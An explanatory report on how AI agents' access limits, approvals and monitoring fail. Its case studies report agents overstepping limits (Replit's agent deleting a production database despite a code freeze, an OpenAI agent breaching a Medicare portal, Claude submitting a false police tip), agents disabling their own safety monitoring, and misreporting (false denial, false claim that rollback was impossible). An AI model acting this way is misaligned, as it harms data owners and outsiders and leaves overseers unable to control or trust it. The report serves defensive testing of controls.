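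Delaying a fix can also be unsafe. Once OpenAI recognised the sycophancy problem, it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the harm. The next day it began a rollback to the old model, which took about 24 hours. A rule that every prompt change must wait for a full review would have left the faulty version running unaltered for longer. Companies need a fast way to withdraw a change or reduce an agent's authority, with the full review afterwards.

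A reasonable compromise is to run automated tests on the complete current agent for every change and keep full human reviews for a few triggers. These could include any new credential or tool that can change data, any increase in what the agent may do without approval, and a fixed date in case small changes have added up. The tests should include unusual conditions, such as a session resumed after several hours, because tests that started a new session would have missed Anthropic's caching fault.

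People from outside the team should take part in the occasional full reviews. Vaughan recommends regular study by outside observers, with new ones each year so that they don't absorb the organisation's assumptions. She notes that NASA repeatedly disregarded outside experts, so the reviewers need enough authority to stop an expansion. Extra safeguards can make a system more complex and create new mistakes, which is a reason to remove old rules as well as add new ones.

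If allow-rules and exceptions expired after, say, 30 days, forgotten ones would lapse unless someone renewed them. Renewals would add work, and users might click through them as they do other prompts. A company could reduce that problem by sending commands under lapsed rules to an automated reviewer and asking a person only about rules that reach production.

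## Which controls failed in real incidents, and how long did detection take?

Experiments usually test one control at a time, but real incidents often get past several. Public incident reports can show how controls fail together, but not how often agents cause harm, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong.

### What the incident collections contain

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation. The registry separates realised harm, in which a real person or organisation suffered a consequence, from demonstrations that harm was possible.

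| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realised harm, but this share depends heavily on what researchers publish. If they disclosed another 100 weaknesses that had harmed no one, the share would fall to 31% even though no agent had become safer.

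The 92 failures without an adversary include destructive commands and unwanted publication of material. Some involve autonomous machines with no language model. A generative AI system itself took the action in only 38 of the 92.

The registry contains little evidence about which controls failed, because the sources for 390 of its 487 records don't describe how any control performed. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates or to judge how well controls work. They also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products.

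*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a project that collects incident reports and rebuilds some of the incidents offline. From 253 reports, the researchers selected 199 incidents in which an action the agent chose caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. Language models did most of the searching and labelling. One of the researchers checked 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with all the labels.

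The most common cause was untrusted instructions, such as text that an attacker plants in a web page. They caused 82 incidents (41%), but nearly all of these were demonstrations by researchers.

| | Demonstrated by researchers | Harm in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 89 | 72 |
| Incidents with an attacker | 88 | 10 |
| Prompt injection | 76 | 2 |

(The other 38 incidents came from vendors' evaluations and threat reports.)

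Data loss was the most common harm, occurring in 32 of the 72 real-world incidents. Data disclosure and containment breaches accounted for 10 each. In 23 incidents, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or recipient. In another 21, it took a high-impact action that would have required confirmation, a limit or narrower access in a human process.

A company that knew only the 41% figure might spend most of its budget on detecting prompt injection, which would not stop an agent from running an ordinary command on the wrong database. Prompt injection may be more common in practice than two cases in 72 suggests, because a victim may never notice that an agent sent a copy of their data to an attacker, while a deleted database is hard to overlook.

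The third collection comes from users' complaints. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) started with 16,586 issues about 13 AI coding tools and models, posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. They confirmed 547 safety failures and rated 326 of them (60%) high or critical. Data loss occurred in 170. People are more likely to post about a serious failure than a trivial one, so the 60% doesn't describe coding agents' failures in general. The rating scale also counts a wasted $2,400 as critical.

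A developer asked an agent to set up infrastructure for a small development dataset, and the agent chose a database that cost $375 a month. The developer found out six months later, when a $2,400 cloud bill arrived. The whole environment should have cost about $30. Everything had worked, so there was no fault to investigate, but a spending alert would probably have caught the problem in the first month.

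Incident reports also contain errors. Wang and colleagues compared each report with the most detailed source they could find and corrected 76 of the 253, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name. Two reports contradicted their sources. In one, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

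### Why harm seems to rise with autonomy

In the registry, more autonomous agents appear to do more harm. Among the 336 records in which a generative system took the action, the share with realised harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous agents. The last column below gives the share of records from real use, meaning attacks in the wild and failures without an adversary.

| Autonomy shown in the event | Records | With realised harm | From real use |
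|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% |
| Needs approval for consequential actions | 25 | 8% | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 31% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 56% |

The two percentage columns are similar because events from real use nearly always involve harm, while disclosures and demonstrations almost never do. For assistants, 6 of the 7 records from real use involve harm, as do 30 of the 33 for fully autonomous agents. Assistants have a low overall harm rate mainly because researchers have published 76 weaknesses and demonstrations involving them.

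Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the rates for the full catalogue as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of record types. The steady rise disappeared, and the rates became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. This doesn't show that autonomy is safe either, since the approval group has only one or two records in each category of real use.

Nobody knows how many runs there were at each autonomy level, and reweighting can't supply those counts. Suppose the 7 harmful assistant records came from 10,000 runs and the 32 harmful records for fully autonomous agents came from 100,000. The assistants would then have caused harm more than twice as often, in 0.07% of runs compared with 0.032%. If the run counts were reversed, the autonomous agents would have by far the higher rate.

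Kumar and colleagues also base the autonomy label on how independently the agent acted during the incident, regardless of what the product normally allows. If a user turns off approval prompts and the agent then deletes a folder, they label the system as more autonomous, although they would label the same product with prompts on as one that needs approval.

Autonomy plausibly still increases risk, because removing an approval step removes a chance to stop a harmful action. Showing that it does would require comparing similar agents on similar tasks.

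The six cases below give more detail about controls than the collections do. The useful questions for each case are what the agent could access, who approved the action, what the records showed, and who noticed the problem and when.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, a software development platform. The agent deleted the app's production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

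The agent could do this because Replit used one database for both development and live data. According to SaaStr, the shared database was the biggest issue, and Lemkin hadn't known about it.

Nobody approved the deletion. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which bars all changes to the software, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. But Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so it would hold only if the agent obeyed.

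Lemkin noticed the loss himself. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes a post in which he suspected that the agent had deleted the database since his last session. The posts suggest he discovered the deletion around 18 July, probably within a day of it happening. He was working on the app daily, so he was likely to notice quickly.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried a rollback anyway, and by 19 July he had reported that it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, according to TechTarget. That could explain the false claim without any intent to deceive. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have treated a recoverable loss as permanent.

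Fortune (2025) reports that Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases. It also improved its rollback system and began work on a planning-only mode for the agent. SaaStr notes that this mode still doesn't truly enforce a freeze. Separating the databases is the stronger fix because it protects live data even when the agent ignores an instruction.

Wang and colleagues tested the explanation by recreating the incident with five current models. When the project's tests used the production database, the models wiped its records in about half the runs. They lost no records in 15 runs with a temporary database. These results are good evidence that the shared database is dangerous even with newer models, but weaker evidence about the original deletion, because the recreated agent caused the damage by running tests, whereas SaaStr says Replit's agent ran destructive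 commands after its queries came back empty.

### The AWS outage involving Kiro

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* takes this account from the Financial Times, which spoke to four people familiar with the matter.

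Amazon disputes that AI caused the interruption and attributes it to user error, specifically a misconfigured role. It says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The incident affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one region, and Amazon says no customers contacted it about the interruption.

The two accounts agree about the access problem. Amazon told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". The Financial Times reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, so the overly broad role also expanded what the agent could do. The controls over the agent still failed, even though Amazon is right that a person with that role could have caused the same outage.

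Approval failed too. According to the Financial Times, the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, although such changes normally require it. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, but users can change that setting. It is unclear from these accounts whether someone had turned the prompts off or approved the action. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests it also saw a gap in approval.

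The interruption lasted 13 hours, though staff may have noticed it within minutes. Amazon wrote an internal review, but the public learned of Kiro's role only in February 2026, from unnamed employees. The Stack says AWS publishes only about one full post-mortem a year. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving a different AI tool, but Amazon says it is entirely false that a second event affected AWS.

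### Amazon's retail outages

Four severe incidents hit Amazon's retail website in a single week in March 2026. During the worst, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. AI's role is even harder to establish here, because the evidence comes from leaked documents that Amazon disputes.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of the previous year. The Financial Times, which saw both versions, reported that this reference was removed before the meeting.

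Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon adds that its systems let the mistake have a wider effect than it should have.

According to Amazon, an engineer made the harmful change and the AI tool only gave advice. If so, an approval prompt for the agent's own actions would not have helped, because the engineer was already making the decision. The controls that might have worked were a check on the age of the wiki page and a limit on how much of the website one change could affect.

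Customers' problems made the outages obvious immediately, but any connection with AI tools was much harder to find. If the original document was right, the pattern had lasted at least five months by the time of the meeting. The public evidence doesn't show whether the deletion hid an embarrassing cause or corrected a mistaken one.

Amazon's response is also in dispute. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing such a rule, but senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop, according to documents obtained by CNBC.

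A sign-off rule of this kind would apply only if someone knows that AI contributed to a change. An engineer who reads an agent's advice and then types the change by hand may not think to label it as AI-assisted. A rule based on what the change could break would avoid that problem and also catch mistakes that don't involve AI.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent got around the site's restrictions while researching public spending on medicines for an internal OpenAI evaluation.

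The agent accessed public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names. The portal doesn't hold patients' medical histories or bank details, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. OpenAI says its models took actions that OpenAI didn't intend, so the agent had no approval from OpenAI or the government to get around the restrictions.

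| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity | 89 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | 98 |

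OpenAI found the breach while looking for misaligned activity by its models, so it had kept enough of a record to reconstruct what happened, but nobody had acted on that record for 54 days. The government's systems didn't detect the breach, and a government investigation will examine why, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026).

OpenAI said it spent the next 30 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. During that time, OpenAI knew that the portal had a weakness, but Services Australia, the agency that could repair it, did not. A brief early warning would have let the agency fix the portal while OpenAI kept investigating. OpenAI sent the notification to a public mailbox for reporting vulnerabilities, and the news took another five days to reach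 the Signals Directorate.

Services Australia has itself often taken longer than thirty days to report a breach. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that the agency reported to the privacy regulator. In 117 of them (71%), it reported the breach at least 50 days after learning of it. The comparison is imperfect because the agency was informing a regulator, while OpenAI was informing the organisation its agent had broken into, and a delay in telling the victim leaves it exposed.

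Wang and colleagues rebuilt this incident too. In their version, the browser has a saved sign-in that opens a restricted area. Five models used it in 14 of 15 runs, and none entered the area in the 30 control runs. The technical details of the real breach were not public when the government announced it, so the real agent may have entered by a different route. Still, the result suggests that the problem isn't confined to one company's model.

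### A false police tip

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The police, who had marked the tip as spam, called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable".

Unlike an agent that deletes a database, this agent probably didn't need any special access. Any agent that can reach the internet and fill in forms can submit a tip to a website that accepts them from the public. Narrowing the agent's credentials would not have helped. Anthropic would have had to restrict the agent to reading websites, limit it to approved sites, or require approval before it submitted anything.

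The spam label may have limited the harm, but it didn't identify an AI agent as the source, so the police could see a bad tip without knowing where it came from. Anthropic was better placed to connect the tip to a run by one of its models, provided someone looked at the records.

Anthropic disclosed the case in October together with other unintended actions on real websites. It called the impact minimal in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is a strong control, but it prevents Anthropic from testing how agents behave on the live internet.

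### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested that the agents may have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

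The agents had effective authority over the controls meant to monitor them. This is a failure of separation of duties, and it can occur without hostile intent. A company would not normally let an employee switch off the camera that films the till, even for a good reason.

Approval failed because the agents inferred permission that nobody had clearly given. Anthropic's classifier made the same kind of mistake with vague requests. A person who gives a routine instruction can't refuse a monitoring change they don't know the agent is about to make.

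Incidents of this kind also make detection times unreliable. If monitoring is off for a day, an investigator can measure how long the gap went unnoticed, but may not be able to find out everything the agent did during it. An alert when monitoring stops would at least shorten the gap.

### The failure that recurs

The table sets the six cases side by side.

| Case | Failure of access limits | Failure of approval | Detection and notification |
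|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Development work could change live data | The code freeze was only an instruction | The user noticed, probably within a day |
| Kiro | The engineer's role was too broad | No second person had to approve | The interruption lasted 13 hours; the press reported Kiro's role two months later |
| Amazon retail | One mistake could affect too much of the website | An engineer accepted outdated advice | Customers noticed the outages at once; AI's role is still in dispute |
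| Medicare | The agent got past the portal's restrictions | Nobody authorised the access | OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and 30 more to report it |
| Police tip | The agent could submit a form on a live website | Nobody asked for a false tip | About two months to detection and report |
| OpenAI monitoring | The agents could weaken the monitoring | The agents inferred permission from routine instructions | OpenAI disclosed both cases in October 2026 |

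Excessive access is the clearest recurring failure. In every case except the retail outages, the agent could do something that its task didn't require or its operator didn't want. This fits the findings of ROGUE-AI, which attributes 44 of its 72 real-world incidents to wrong targets or unchecked authority.

This conclusion looks stronger in hindsight than it is, because after almost any incident an investigator can point to a permission that would have prevented the harm. Removing that permission is a practical control only if the agent can still do useful work without it. Replit's agent clearly could have, because an agent can develop an app without touching live data. But the Medicare agent needed to visit websites to find public statistics, so OpenAI could not simply have cut off its access and expected it to do the same task.

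Instructions that nobody enforced contributed as well. Replit's agent ignored a freeze, and OpenAI's agents read permission into routine requests.

Detection was fast when the harm interrupted someone's work. Lemkin's data disappeared from an app he used every day, and Amazon's customers couldn't buy anything. Detection took weeks or months when the harm fell on an outsider or the task seemed to have succeeded, as with the Medicare portal, the police tip and the $2,400 cloud bill. A company that relies on users to report problems will tend to miss failures like these. It could look for them by regularly checking its agents' outside connections, form submissions and spending.

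### How publicity biases the sample

These six cases are not typical of agent failures. All but the Replit case come from Amazon, OpenAI or Anthropic, which have many users and attract reporters when they make mistakes. In the Replit case, Lemkin had a large audience and posted about the deletion as it unfolded. If an agent at a regional insurer deletes a table and someone restores it within hours, the insurer has little reason to tell anyone.

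Sources that publish a lot also distort the collections. In the registry, one independent research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted. Removing that website's records raises the share with realised harm from 24% to 31%, and removing those from the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Companies with good disclosure programmes also appear more often, so a long list of incidents may partly reflect a company's honesty. People seldom report an action that a control stopped, so controls that work rarely appear in the collections.

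Ordinary coding sessions contain much milder failures. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions for *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* and found 16,118 episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer wanted. In 90.5% of these, the result was extra effort or lost trust rather than irreversible damage to a system. But a language model rated the severity, and it matched expert judgement on only 64% of a test sample.

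Tang and colleagues also counted an episode only if the developer objected in the conversation. Their study includes many small failures that would never make the news, but it leaves out any that the developer missed or fixed without comment. The original session in which the agent set up the $375-a-month database would have contained no such objection.

The growth in incidents is equally hard to interpret. ROGUE-AI includes 63 incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 to 77. Agents may be causing more harm, but companies are also using them more, and the laboratories have begun searching their old records and publishing what they find.

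Detection times are also biased, because they exclude incidents that nobody has found yet. Suppose a company's agents cause ten harmful incidents on 1 June, and staff find five after one day and the other five after 200 days. A review on 1 October would list only the first five, with an average detection time of one day, although the average for all ten is 100.5 days. The delays of about two months in the Medicare and police cases could therefore be short compared with those of incidents still undetected.

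## How can an organisation find its gaps before an incident?

An organisation can find weak controls before an incident by tracing the ways an agent could cause harm, then testing the controls that apply to each. The tests described here are harmless because they run on the organisation's own systems and use invented records or a copy of the database.

Larch is an invented company that sells garden furniture online. Its database agent works through support tickets, correcting addresses and merging duplicate customer records. To merge two records, the agent moves all the orders to one and deletes the other. The harness sends any change that affects more than one record to one of three supervisors for approval, which happens about 200 times a day. An alarm goes off if anyone deletes a whole table. Larch has never had an incident with the agent.

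### Tracing the routes to harm

Larch starts by listing the outcomes it wants to avoid and working out how the agent could cause them. One way to do this is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering that builds on the work of Nancy Leveson at MIT. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide it into four steps:

1. Name the losses, meaning harms that the people involved would find unacceptable, and the hazards, meaning states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Turn each hazard around to get a constraint.
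2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback comes back.
3. List the ways in which each control action could be unsafe.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might happen.

One of Larch's losses is that customers don't get what they paid for. One hazard that could lead to this loss is that genuine customer records are missing from the live database. The first constraint is that nobody may remove genuine records. If records are removed anyway, a second constraint requires staff to notice and restore them before the next deliveries go out.

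In Larch's control structure, the agent controls the database, the supervisors control some of the agent's actions, and an on-call engineer can withdraw its credentials. According to Leveson and Thomas, a control action can be unsafe in only four ways. The table applies these to two of Larch's control actions.

| | Agent merges two records | Engineer withdraws the agent's credentials |
|---|---|---|
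| Doesn't happen when needed | A customer with two records gets two deliveries | The agent goes on deleting genuine records |
| Happens and causes harm | The agent merges two people with the same name | The delivery system used the same credentials and stops |
| Wrong time or order | The agent merges records before the backup has finished | The deletions are already over |
| Stops too soon or lasts too long | A bulk merge halts halfway, leaving orders without a customer | The engineer restores access before anyone has found the cause |

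Merging records is the agent's job, so analysts have to specify the contexts in which a merge is unsafe. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to keep an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail. Larch therefore can't remove "merges two people with the same name" from its list just because a supervisor approves merges.

The fourth step often reveals faulty feedback. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes a Google program that trims the computing quotas of services that don't use them fully. In 2021, it received a wrong figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could step in, but nobody received notice of the pending cut, which took effect and caused a significant outage. Larch finds a smaller problem of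 the same kind. Its approval prompt gives the number of records in a merge but not the names and addresses, so a supervisor can't tell whether the two customers are the same person.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that each STPA analysis at Google takes engineer-weeks, and that the analyses have found hundreds of scenarios before they led to an outage. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites an earlier Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Finding the same flaws at the design stage would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though that is Google's own judgement in hindsight. Leveson and Thomas, who are not neutral, report that STPA beat older methods in every comparison, at lower cost.

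There is much less evidence on using STPA for AI agents. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that people have only recently begun to apply it to frontier AI, and Mylius demonstrates the method but does not test it. Mylius also suggests that language models could do much of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) says this would introduce new hazards, such as unlogged model calls and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. If Larch uses a model to fill in its tables, someone who knows the database should check the control structure first.

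Once Larch knows which effects matter, it can trace the agent's effective authority backwards from them. For example, it lists every account that can delete a customer record, then checks whether the agent can use any of those accounts or trigger something that does. Starting with the agent's permissions would miss anything it does through another program.

| Route to deleting a record | Does a supervisor approve it? | What the agent's log contains |
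|---|---|---|
| Delete command in the database tool | Yes, if it affects more than one record | The command |
| Clean-up script, which runs under an administrator's account | No | The start of the script, but not its deletions |
| Merge function in the support software, which has its own account | No | The request, but not the changes to the database |

Larch had thought of approval as a control on deletions, but it covers only one route of three.

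### Comparing two logs

The list of routes includes only those Larch's staff could think of. To check it, Larch runs the agent on a week of old tickets, using a copy of the database that nobody else is using, so the agent must have caused every write. The database's log shows 1,000 writes and the agent's log shows 870. All 870 match entries in the database's log, so the agent's log is missing the other 130, or 13%.

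Larch traces 104 of the missing writes to the clean-up script and 23 to the support software. The last three come from an import job that loads any spreadsheet saved in a shared folder, and the agent had saved one there. Nobody had thought of that route, so Larch adds it to the table.

Larch should look at what the missing writes did before deciding how urgent they are, because the 13% doesn't measure the danger. The 870 recorded writes might all be address corrections, while the script's 104 could include every deletion.

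Matching individual entries matters because comparing only totals can understate the gap. Suppose the database log shows 1,000 writes and the agent's log shows 870, a difference of 130. If the database had rejected 20 of the agent's 870 writes, only 850 would match, and 150 would be missing from the agent's log. Both logs also have to be counted in the same unit, either commands or rows, since a single command can change 300 rows.

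The comparison is also reliable only if the database's own log is complete. Larch can test this by making 20 marked changes to an invented customer's record through each route and checking that they all appear in the log. Comparing writes doesn't reveal leaks, so Larch also compares the agent's log with the email server's list of sent messages.

Testing the agent with old tickets on a copy of the database can't show everything it does in live work. Larch should repeat the comparison on the live database, but the clean-up script and the support software also work there for other people under the same accounts. Until Larch can separate the agent's writes from these other writes, it can't calculate a reliable percentage. Salomon and colleagues combined similar logs to reconstruct the case of the two dropped tables.

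### Testing the reviewers

Larch now knows which changes reach a supervisor, but not whether supervisors catch the bad ones. Before testing the supervisors, it confirms that the approval prompts are switched on, because most of the review failures that Zhong and colleagues collected involved automatic approval.

The test works like Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers. The harness occasionally shows a supervisor an invented request they should refuse, such as merging the records of two people who share a name but live in different towns. The request doesn't run any command, so approving it changes nothing. Larch tells supervisors that tests will happen but not when, and uses the results to improve the prompts, not to punish anyone.

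Reid and colleagues recommend tests of this kind and also suggest replaying past near misses. The right answer to a real past request may not be obvious, so they would have someone judge it with plenty of time, then compare that judgement with what reviewers decide under their normal workload.

Suppose the supervisors refuse all 60 invented requests. Their true miss rate could still be about 5%. If p is the true miss rate, the chance of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

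p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 tests, p is 4.9%. The approximation 3/n gives 5%. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, Larch would need 299 tests without a miss.

In practice, Larch's supervisors do much worse, approving 42 of the 60 requests, a miss rate of 70% (95% range roughly 57% to 80%). They missed 27 of the 30 requests that used Larch's ordinary prompt and 15 of the 30 that added the customers' names and addresses. The extra detail clearly helps, but the control is still weak because supervisors miss half of the bad merges even with it.

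Those ranges assume that the tests are independent, but 60 requests sent to three people are not fully independent. If one supervisor approves everything, 20 of the results mostly reflect that person's habit. Hossain and colleagues allowed for this in their experiment on approval screens, because treating all 960 decisions as independent would have overstated its precision. Larch should at least look at each supervisor's results separately. It should also count the harmless requests that supervisors refuse.

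The invented requests need to be rare, because supervisors who see many of them will soon expect bad requests and catch more than they normally do. At one for every 50 real requests, Larch can run four a day and reach 60 in 15 working days. To finish in one day, it would have to make a quarter of all requests fake. At four a day, 299 tests would take 75 working days, so Larch can't realistically show that people miss fewer than 1% of bad requests. It could run 299 tests on an automated reviewer in an afternoon.

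Some of the requests should be harmful only because of earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues tested two fuller screens, and with each one people approved 7 of the 30 unsafe requests that depended on a chain of steps. Arranging the facts around the consequence made no difference to how many of these requests people approved.

### Replaying past runs

A second hazard is that Larch's agent, which also emails customers, could send one customer's details to another. Reading a record and sending an email are each routine on their own, so Larch writes a rule about the order. Once the agent has opened one customer's record, it may not email a different customer in the same run.

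*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) derives such rules from an STPA-style analysis. In its example, a calendar agent moves a meeting that clashes with a private medical appointment, then reveals the appointment in an email to a colleague. One rule keeps private details out of emails to people who aren't attending the event. Another requires the agent to email every attendee after it changes an event. Rules like the second catch missing actions, which a list of forbidden sequences would not.

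Larch tests its rule on 4,000 runs from the past three months. Following Hossain and colleagues, it sorts the runs into three groups rather than two.

| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Allowed | 3,716 |
| Violation | 64 |
| Unknown, because part of the record is missing | 220 |

Staff read the 64 violations and find four real leaks. In the other 60, the agent had merged two records of the same person and then written to that person. Larch adds an exception for merges a supervisor has confirmed, which leaves 11 flagged runs, including all four leaks. The 220 unknown runs cannot be counted as safe. They mostly involve the support software, which the log comparison had already shown to be a blind spot.

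Four leaks are too few to test the rule properly, so Larch also writes 20 invented runs that break it, each paired with a harmless version. Hossain and colleagues used similar matched pairs to evaluate a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of runs in which one agent caused an unsafe effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, though the agent completed slightly fewer harmless tasks. Doshi and colleagues checked their rules only in a formal model, where leaks occurred without the rules but not with them. This is weak evidence about how the rules would perform in a live system, where someone has to label the private data correctly.

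A replay can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal. The agent might have saved the details in a note and sent them in the next run. Larch therefore needs to run the agent on the copy with the rule switched on before relying on the result.

### Testing changes together, then removing them

Larch has made six changes to the agent since its last full review, and each passed its own test. The changes could still cause harm in combination. Leveson and Thomas describe such a case from Washington State, where a car-hire company fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When hire cars travelled on ferries with their engines off, the device disabled them and nobody could drive them off, even though the device and the ferries were both working properly.

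So Larch tests the agent with all six changes in place, running each of 40 tasks five times because the agent may act differently each time. In 12 of the 200 runs, the agent merges the records of two different people.

To find the cause, Larch removes one change at a time and repeats the 200 runs. Four of the changes make little difference when removed, and the agent still makes between 9 and 14 wrong merges each time. It makes none in 200 runs when Larch removes its memory of past tickets, and none when Larch restores the older, longer instructions. In both cases the true error rate is probably below 1.5%, compared with 6% before. The two changes seem to cause the problem together. The agent remembers a ticket in which matching names were enough, and the shortened instructions no longer tell it to compare addresses.

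The test takes 200 runs with all six changes in place and 200 with each one removed, for a total of 1,400. Testing every combination would take 12,800. But if either of two changes could cause the error alone, removing just one would not stop it, and the shorter test would miss both causes. When no single removal helps, Larch has to remove changes in pairs.

Larch can test its controls in the same way. It switches off the supervisors' approval on the copy and counts how many more wrong merges go through. If there are few or none, approval adds little to the other controls on those tasks.

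The choice of tasks matters as much as the number of runs. Kumar and colleagues compared their incident registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. Every test involves an attacker, so the set misses failures that happen without one. To cover those failures, Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the workload, the state of the system, the permissions and the recovery from errors. Reid and colleagues would also introduce faults, such as late replies and contradictory results. Larch's 40 tasks might include a merge that stops halfway and a backup that is still running.

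### Rehearsing the stop

If the agent starts deleting real records, the on-call engineer has to stop it. Larch rehearses this on a Sunday evening and times each step. For the rehearsal, a second copy of the agent deletes made-up customer records from the test database.

| Step | Minutes after the alert |
|---|---|
| The engineer opens the alert | 12 |
| The engineer works out which agent is responsible | 31 |
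| A manager authorises the stop | 44 |
| The engineer stops the agent | 46 |
| The engineer withdraws the credentials | 58 |
| The last open database connection closes | 73 |

Stopping the agent after 46 minutes didn't stop the deletions, because the clean-up script it had started was still running. Withdrawing the credentials didn't stop them either. Many databases check a password only when a program connects, so the script kept its open connection for another 15 minutes. At 40 deletions a minute, Larch would have lost 2,920 records.

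The engineer needed 19 minutes to identify the agent because several programs share its account, and waited 13 minutes for the manager. The whole sequence would take 28 minutes if giving the agent its own account cut identification to two minutes, the engineer were allowed to stop the agent without asking, and withdrawing credentials also closed open connections. The agent would delete 1,120 records in that time, which is still a lot. A database limit on deletions per hour would prevent more deletions than a faster response from the engineer.

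Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent and withdraw its access. They also recommend that stopping an agent should stop any agents it has started, with time limits in case one keeps running. They report no tests of these measures, so a company has to test whether its own stop mechanism works.

### Recording a gap and proving the repair

The tests have given Larch a list of gaps, which will soon be out of date unless Larch keeps a record for each one. Salomon and colleagues propose a lifecycle with five stages: confirm that the agent can cause the harmful effect, establish what is affected and assign an owner, decide whether to repair the gap or accept the risk, make the change, and verify it. Their minimum record has eight fields, which Larch fills in for the clean-up script.

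| Field | Larch's entry |
|---|---|
| Name and type | Agent can delete customer records through the clean-up script; credentials too broad |
| Period and scope | Since 9 March 2026, when the script got an administrator's account; live customer database |
| What the agent may do | Merge two records when a ticket asks for it; no ticket or policy allows bulk deletion |
| What it can do, and what is missing | Delete any customer record; no approval and no limit |
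| Evidence | 104 writes missing from the agent's log; the script's permissions |
| Owner and decision | Head of databases; repair by 18 December 2026 |
| Repair | Run the script under an account that can't delete customers |
| Proof of closure | Empty until the tests below succeed |

Salomon and colleagues want a repair to change the agent's authority or the controls on it. An alarm for large deletions wouldn't be enough by itself, because the agent could still do the same damage.

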